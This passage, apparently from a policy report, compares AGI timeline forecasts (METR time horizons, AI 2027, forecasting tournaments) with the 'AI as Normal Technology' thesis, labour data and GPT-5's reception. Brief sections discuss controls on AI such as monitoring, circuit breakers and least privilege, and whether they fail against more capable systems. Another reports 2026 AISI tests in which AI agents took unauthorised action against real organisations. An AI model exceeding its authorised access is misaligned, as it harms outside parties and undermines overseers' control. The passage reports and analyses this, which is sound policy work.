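5. They plotted the horizons against the models' release dates.

The curve in the fourth step has this equation:

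p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half.

For o3, h was about 110 minutes. The task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If we assume a factor of five for o3, it would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks, which makes β about 0.86 with natural logarithms. The equation then gives o3 a 22% chance on an eight-hour task. So o3 would fail some tasks shorter than its 110-minute horizon and complete some longer ones.

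GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. GPT-4's was about four minutes, according to a reanalysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Among models released from 2024 onwards, it doubled roughly every 143 days, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this faster trend because it relied on only seven models.

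These rates give a rough idea of what an official could have expected for "next year". Extrapolated from o3 in April 2025, the long-run rate gives a horizon of about 15 hours, or two days' work, by the end of 2026, and the faster rate gives about 38 hours, or a working week. Either would be a remarkable change in a technology that had recently been unable to add four-digit numbers reliably, but would not amount to a machine that matches people at everything, even within software.

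Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster trend continued. They said these estimates concerned software tasks and were not a forecast of AGI.

### Three objections to the trend

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Computers could score the results automatically, whereas real work often involves other people, scarce resources and changing circumstances. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". At any given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at about the same pace on these as on the cleaner ones. This suggests that messiness delays when models can do a task but doesn't slow their rate of improvement. The evidence is limited because even METR's messiest tasks are less messy than work such as running a department.

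The kinds of failure also changed. In 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs by an early version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 unsuccessful runs, but it gave up too soon in 16.

A second problem is that the human time depends on who does the task. When METR tried the method on real issues from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. Measured against someone who knows the project well, o3's 110 minutes might therefore be closer to 6 to 22 minutes. At the long-run rate, AI would need about 16 to 28 months to make up the difference.

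The 50% success rate is also open to criticism, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI will take about 14 months to go from completing a task 50% of the time to completing it 80% of the time. The 80% horizon had been doubling almost exactly as fast as the 50% one, so a stricter standard again means a later date on the same trend. Some work needs much higher reliability than 80%, but METR had too few tasks to measure performance at that level with confidence. On the curve assumed above for o3, the model would reach a 95% success rate only on tasks of under four minutes.

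The time a task takes a person is also only an approximate measure of its difficulty for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people but hard for AI. The 2026 reanalysis, which used a larger set of 228 tasks, found human time to be a good guide overall, with a noticeable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. It also favours reporting the whole success curve, because the 50% point leaves out so much.

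These objections make METR's numbers a poor basis for a precise AGI date. They are weaker objections to the finding that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, and officials could have cited that finding without relying on anyone who sold AI.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters used the trend

One of the two models in *Timelines Forecast* extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do until AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and assumes that this length doubles about every 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed widely about how long the tasks had to become. Jurkovic's middle estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years.

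Ten years is roughly 20,000 working hours, about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At 4.5 months each, these would take 73 months and end in the spring of 2031. But Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case the same growth would take only 37 months and end in the spring of 2028. (Both calculations leave out the authors' smaller adjustments, such as those for cost and speed.)

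If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon would then become infinite before the end of 2028, so the disagreement between a month and a half and ten years matters much less. One argument for this assumption is that a person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. Kwa and colleagues also noted that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. But the evidence that doublings were getting shorter came from a handful of models, and the assumption brought the date forward by three years in this calculation.

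The forecasters acknowledged that they relied heavily on intuition, and their models proved fragile. In May 2025, Lifland revised the time-horizon model after feedback, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. The forecasters later found a programming error in their second model that had made its median about nine months too early.

Much of the gap between the 2028 and 2033 forecasts came from disagreement over how far success on tests would carry over to real work. FutureSearch's forecasters, who gave 2033, estimated that learning to work without ready-made feedback would take AI 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while Lifland put it at six months and Jurkovic at three. For handling very large codebases, FutureSearch allowed 11 months and the other two allowed three. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* likewise traces the disagreement to different views of what building a superhuman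 coder would take.

### The forecasters' own record

How far forecasters can be used to judge officials depends on how accurate the forecasters were. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, for a tournament. In that tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the specialists gave it 9%.

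That question is still open, but 38 others now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
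| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought all four results were unlikely, and the superforecasters gave each one a lower probability than the specialists did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios favours the specialists by about 65 to 1, but this exaggerates their advantage because the results are not independent.

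The forecasters overestimated progress in clean energy, so they weren't simply timid about new technology. For example, they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, although the rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Buchanan's method of extending the lines on a graph was therefore more respectable than it may have sounded in the interview.

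The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on existential risk, so an official could not have settled the argument about AGI by asking the most accurate forecasters how worried they were.

The institute later set up a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's first results, says the average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, objects that these figures may not be probabilities, because the organisers asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" and someone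 who was 99% sure would both have answered 30%. The objection seems sound, so the 23% is at best a loose indication of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The answers to this narrower question were easier to interpret. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

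By 2025 some forecasters were doing better. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were almost exactly right about two difficult tests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too optimistic about one software test and too pessimistic about computer use and about cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

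They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later, so the results again left the argument about AGI unsettled.

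The *AI 2027* group overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated it. FutureSearch reports that Lifland's and Jurkovic's median forecasts both moved later during 2025, Lifland's to roughly 2032. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), members of the group judged that events had moved about 70% to 90% as fast as their scenario.

### Which official dates were within the range of opinion?

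Von der Leyen's date of 2026 is defensible only if AI that approaches human reasoning is defined loosely. If it means something like Metaculus's weakly general system, the medians of January 2026 and September 2027 fall on either side of her date. If she meant AGI, as her critics assumed, her date was well outside the range and too early, and the probabilities forecasters gave were too low to justify saying "we expect". Lifland and Jurkovic, among the most aggressive forecasters anywhere, gave only about a 10% chance of even a superhuman coder by 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2027.

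Forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, which was a good reason for the Commission to choose an earlier date than theirs, but not one as early as it chose. The 421 forecasters of 2025 had seen many of those earlier mistakes and already expected rapid progress, and half of them still did not expect human-level machines before 2030.

Even the industry had sometimes been more careful. In the same month as Buchanan's interview, Barfield quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of von der Leyen's three sources, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". If the Commission relied on remarks like that, it turned a possibility into an expectation. European policymakers also had more cautious wording available. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a review of the evidence by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, concluded that transformative effects "could emerge within years rather than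 decades".

The AI Continent plan can't be placed inside or outside the range, because it gave no date for its leap "towards" AGI and didn't say what would count as completing it. METR's trend did support the plan's claim that the next models would be considerably more capable.

Buchanan's and Kyle's dates were towards the early end of the range. Buchanan's "before the end of the decade" roughly matched the 421 forecasters and was a year or so earlier than Metaculus's dates for general AI. Kyle's deadline of 2029 fell between Jurkovic's and Lifland's dates for the superhuman coder, a milestone short of full AGI, so it was a bolder prediction than it looks. The researchers' survey implies only about a 14% chance by 2029, if we draw a straight line between its published points.

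Even 14% would have justified a good deal of preparation. Ó hÉigeartaigh made the point to AFP by comparing AGI to a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, which he thought governments would spend some time planning for.

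## The argument that AI is a normal technology, applied to government planning

Even if governments knew when AGI would arrive, they would not know how soon it would change people's jobs, hospitals or tax bills. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that such changes would take decades, even if AI improved quickly. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral student. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published their essay on 15 April 2025, six days after the European Commission released its AI Continent plan.

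In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and expect AI to transform society in a similar way, gradually and under human control. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the stages between a laboratory result and a change in the economy. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use through society, which can require new laws and new ways of organising firms. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference split the last part of this process into early adoption and adaptation. The table applies these stages to electricity as well as AI.

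| Stage | Electricity | Language models | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The dynamo, which generates current | The models themselves | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Electric motors for factories | AI code editors | Learning from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | An owner replaces steam power in an existing factory | People make simple apps with AI | Time to change habits and learn the risks |
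| Adaptation | Owners redesign factories and jobs | Highly personalised software | Reorganisation, training and law |

Electrification is the essay's main historical example. The economic historian Paul David found that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept this layout gained little. Productivity rose once owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out the details by experiment.

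An official in 1885 could have predicted the dynamo's technical progress perfectly and still been wrong by decades about when it would raise output. A minister who correctly predicts when AGI will arrive could make the same mistake about its economic effects.

The other stages have their own speed limits. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better technology lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improves the technology. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand it at each step.

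Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

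### Why test scores predict usefulness poorly

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows very little about whether it can practise law. The exam tests remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. The work that would change the profession most if AI could do it is also the hardest to test. Preparing a court filing, for example, takes judgment, and good lawyers may disagree about the best strategy, so a computer can't easily mark the result.

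Forecasts can have the same problem. Metaculus forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040. But the forecast defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so a government could not use it to predict how many professionals AI will replace.

A better test is to build a product and have professionals use it in realistic conditions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, such studies usually find that AI helps workers modestly rather than replacing them, although copywriters and translators have lost many jobs. They are right that test scores can't replace such studies, but the scores may still help predict when AI will be able to do real work. METR's results on messier tasks suggest that messiness delays useful AI but doesn't prevent it.

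### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who worry about superintelligence often place animals, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence instead, and ask how far beyond humans a machine could go. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern humans have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI.

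On this view, a capable AI system becomes dangerous only if it also gains a great deal of power. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving a system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, and would concentrate instead on limiting its power.

"AI as Normal Technology" takes most of its methods for controlling AI from engineering and computer security. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a set limit. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system has access only to what its task requires. The paper opposes having a person approve every decision, because the reviewer would either slow everything down or approve decisions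 without checking them.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to steal a password, as an example of why alignment isn't enough. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agreed that these controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expected them to fail against much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security assumes an enemy with limited skill and resources. The CIA faces stronger enemies, so besides good passwords, it needs to know that its employees aren't Russian spies. The group also thought that intelligence can be a useful concept even if it is vague.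 For example, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

This is a good reason not to rely on outside controls indefinitely. The incidents during AISI's testing in 2026, when AI agents took unauthorised action against real organisations, give each side some support. Tighter restrictions on the agents' access might have prevented the incidents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a specialist government laboratory failed to prevent them, so an ordinary company could fail too.

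### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open models.

Most of the recommendations in "AI as Normal Technology" would be useful whether or not superintelligence is possible. Governments could fund research on risks, build early-warning systems, hire technical experts, protect whistleblowers and require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more. A few measures, such as encouraging companies to release open models, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

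"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic restrictions would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. If licensing left only a few companies with powerful models, thousands of products would depend on each model, and a single flaw could expose them all. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when malicious programs spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only the licensed companies' researchers would have the access needed to study the models' safety. Licensing would also concentrate wealth and power, which the paper treats as a bigger danger than a machine pursuing its own goals.

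"AI as Normal Technology" also makes reducing uncertainty a main goal for policy. It criticizes safety research for focusing on what models could do and rarely examining how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public list of failures and harms, takes its cases from news reports, so it includes only what journalists choose to cover. Governments could require companies to report how people use their systems and how those systems fail, which would help correct the weakness that Whittlestone and Clark identified in 2021.

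Narayanan and Kapoor are less helpful on how much to spend. They reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe because forecasters have neither a record of similar events, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do. That rules out the cost-loss rule for AGI. They prefer to ask whether a policy would still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions were wrong. An early-warning system passes that test whether it costs £10 million or £1 billion, but a finance minister choosing between those budgets needs at least a rough idea of the probability of catastrophe.

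The AI Futures Project compared this attitude with early reactions to Covid. In early March 2020, some people extended the virus's growth curve and expected a pandemic, while others thought this too speculative because nobody had shown that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare for surprises. It works better as an objection to their habit of calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because a speculative risk can still be large.

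### Chip controls, race rhetoric and AGI planning

The 2025 essay gave export controls on hardware as an example of nonproliferation. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), by the same writers, was milder about them. It called the American controls on chips "a modest intervention", because countries often restrict exports to keep a technical lead, and said that reasonable people could disagree about where to draw the line. But it considered the controls much less useful for keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, since the public was at most a few months behind the leading laboratories. AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models roughly agrees with that estimate.

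Whether the controls make sense therefore depends on their purpose. Ben Buchanan had defended them on the grounds that they bought time. If they buy only a few months, those months mainly help a government that uses them to strengthen its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not address the US Commerce Department's military reasons for the controls.

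They are more critical of talk about an AI race with China, which mostly concerns who will build the best model. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new inventions through their economies, and that this has major effects on national power. The first country to build AGI could fall behind one whose firms and hospitals learned to use it sooner. They also don't expect countries to compete by lowering safety standards for civilian uses, because most of the resulting accidents would happen at home. There was no race in nuclear power like the one to build nuclear weapons.

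The Commission's gigafactories would help Europeans train models, which mainly serves the invention stage. A government that accepted the thesis would give more weight to the stages after invention by training workers, publishing usable data, improving the electricity grid and settling who is liable when AI causes harm. Clear rules can speed up adoption. When the US aviation regulator set requirements for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

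The thesis also implies a criticism of the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor favour regulating uses, but warn against treating a whole field such as insurance or hiring as high-risk, because tasks within one field can range from deciding a claim to reading text from a scanned form. They also want public bodies to adopt AI carefully. New York City's chatbot, launched after evidently inadequate testing, told businesses to break the law.

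Governments can accept the thesis that AI is a normal technology and still regulate it. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell points out that the thesis does not count against laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Could AI research bypass slow diffusion?

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious users such as hospitals, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. The group cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can invent a model, turn it into a tool and reorganise its work around it without waiting for anyone else. If the model can do AI research, the next one may come sooner, and AI could become extremely capable before most other organisations have adapted to the current version.

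Suppose, using invented numbers, that invention takes 2 years, product development 3, early adoption 5 and adaptation 15, for a total of 25. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall only to 23.2 years, which illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point. If the resulting AI also halved the length of every later stage, the total would fall to 11.7 years. Faster AI research therefore has a large effect on the economy only if it speeds up the later stages too, and the dispute is over whether it would.

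The AI Futures Project thinks an AI that learned as much from each example as a person does could shorten product development a great deal. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive can't inherently require decades of experience. The group also expects superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies and so remove red tape. This is less convincing as a general answer, because a hospital would still have to retrain its staff and a parliament would still have to vote.

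Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that many of the obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. But they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors. By their own account, the growing evidence in 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research should make their thesis somewhat less likely.

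The disagreement leads to very different advice. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. In 2026 its team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare" (*First look*, 2026). For a government that expects self-improving AI within a few years, such a deal could be worth almost any diplomatic effort. Narayanan and Kapoor would count it among the drastic measures that do harm if AI is a normal technology.

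Some proposals borrow from both sides. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, takes superintelligence seriously but recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Misuse does not wait for diffusion

A criminal can use a new model without redesigning a factory or retraining a workforce. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson focused his criticism on misuse. He agreed that AI was affecting the labour market slowly, but thought its cyber and biological risks justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies could release.

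In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for resilience depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Their example was software that automatically searches for security flaws. These tools have long been better than people at finding flaws on a large scale, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

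They also described the harm restrictions can do. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, it might have held back a very useful technology.

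Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory exposes a weakness in their case for resilience, because defences also have to diffuse. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly protected, and many of these are slow to adopt new technology. An attacker may be able to use a model the day it comes out, while a hospital could need years to replace vulnerable software. AISI's December 2026 cyber test makes this more urgent, though it had no active defenders and so could not show whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall.

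A short delay before release is therefore easier to justify than a permanent licensing system. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They wrote that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They admitted that the federal government had done little to build resilience, because doing so requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. They warned that if this did not change, policymakers would be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

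Some people who don't expect AI to be a normal technology still give similar policy advice. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that rapid progress could give many people access to catastrophic abilities, but she argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, rejects the inference that AI is normal because its impacts arrive gradually. It supports some of the same policies, however, arguing that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. A government can therefore invest in resilience without first deciding how soon AGI will arrive.

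### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop that July, where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all, and the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. This gives the thesis a clear test, but the test could take a decade.

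Neither the *AI 2027* team nor the *AI as Normal Technology* team expected strong AGI before 2029. The *AI 2027* team gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their April estimates. The two groups also agreed that AI might still fail at simple errands in 2029, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website, because rare errors are hard to eliminate.

Both camps advised governments to build enough expertise to follow the AI industry, require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers. They also wanted governments to keep existing AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons on its own, and to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself without the public knowing. Both considered alignment an unsolved problem and wanted other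 safeguards as well.

If people who disagree this much about the future support the same measures, a minister has little reason to delay them until the argument ends. Several of the measures would also make governments less dependent on the industry for information.

### Diffusion and labour data, 2025 to 2026

The two camps cite very different figures for how fast AI is spreading. According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done while using it. In their September 2025 guide, they added that almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

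The figures for doctors are even harder to reconcile. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two studies probably asked about different uses and reached different doctors. A health minister would learn little from either percentage about how far AI had spread without knowing what the doctors used it for.

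Until mid-2026, the American economy showed few signs of disruption. Thompson noted in May that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Kapoor and Narayanan saw this as support for their view and contrasted it with a warning from Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would soon eliminate many white-collar jobs.

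More worrying data came out in November. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on a study by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million that growth at the 2005–2019 rate would have produced. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which helps explain why unemployment stayed low.

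AI may not be the main cause. The researchers pointed to higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. AI is also unlikely to have started the decline, because GPT-4 was only weeks old in April 2023 and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. The total depends on the trend line, since any slowdown after 2019 would show up as missing jobs.

The study's figures on job advertisements are better evidence of an effect from AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs in industries that used AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share had hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of an industry's advertisements, a fall of this size would reduce their share to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Comparing industries helps rule out causes that affect all of them equally, but some of the heaviest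 users of AI may also have hired the most people during the pandemic.

If AI did cause most of the shortfall, its effects are coming faster than the history of electricity would suggest, but they are still far smaller than mass unemployment. The data don't favour either camp, because *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would spread gradually before strong AGI. They are mainly evidence against forecasts that AI would already have replaced a large share of office workers.

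The pace of diffusion matters a great deal for longer-term planning. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. The range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how this affects demand for workers. A labour ministry could prepare for that range without predicting when AGI will arrive. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Such jobs would help unemployed office workers whether AI or high interest rates were the cause.

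### Claims about effects and claims about capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI's effects will be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so they told readers not to take a disappointing model as support for the thesis or an impressive one as evidence against it. The thesis therefore can't show that von der Leyen's date for human-level reasoning was too early. It is better evidence against a budget or an employment policy that assumes sudden economic change.

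They also make several predictions about AI's capabilities, which could prove wrong even if diffusion is slow. They expect AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an online discussion, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

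Whether that has happened depends partly on how reliable such an assistant must be. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues proposed in February 2026 measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability was lagging. For example, an assistant that books the right flight 19 times out of 20 is accurate, but many people would not trust it with their credit card.

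In a May 2026 post for their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records that would show whether the agents had copied existing work. But they accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They called on academics, nonprofits and governments to test such claims independently.

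In a joint statement, the normal-technology and *AI 2027* camps both expected that AI systems in early 2029 would still "not be able to independently discover new science". Given AI's results in mathematics by 2026, that prediction has already failed, and it was a serious mistake about capability. It is much weaker evidence against the normal-technology claim about AI's effects, because a new theorem may take decades to lead to a product that changes anyone's job.

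## August to December 2025: GPT-5 and the warnings of an AI bubble

On 7 August 2025, less than three months after von der Leyen's speech, OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of her three sources and had done much to raise expectations. In late 2024 he said on a podcast that AGI might come in 2025, and in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", as Goldman recalled in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025). In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI called the model "a significant leap in intelligence" and offered it even to free users of ChatGPT.

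Many users were unimpressed. They posted examples of GPT-5's simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, and complained that they could no longer choose older models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. Altman soon brought the older models back and admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things", a remark quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*.

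Expert testers were lukewarm about the model. Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that the mathematician Daniel Litt had noticed no real improvement for his work, and that the consensus was that it was "an incremental improvement". Gary Marcus, who in March had dismissed Klein's dates, wrote on X that nobody with "intellectual integrity" could still believe that pure scaling would lead to AGI.

### What the tests measured

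GPT-5 did well on most tests, but often only slightly better than models released a few months earlier. It scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 88.9% for OpenAI's own o3, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scored 74.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%. OpenAI used 477 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Independent testers also found GPT-5 behind its rivals on some measures of abstract reasoning. But Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* noted that it came first in every category on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

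METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 138 minutes, up from 94 minutes in the same series for o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days earlier. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, the horizon should have grown to about 137 minutes in that time. GPT-5 was therefore almost exactly on trend, though METR's margin of error ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

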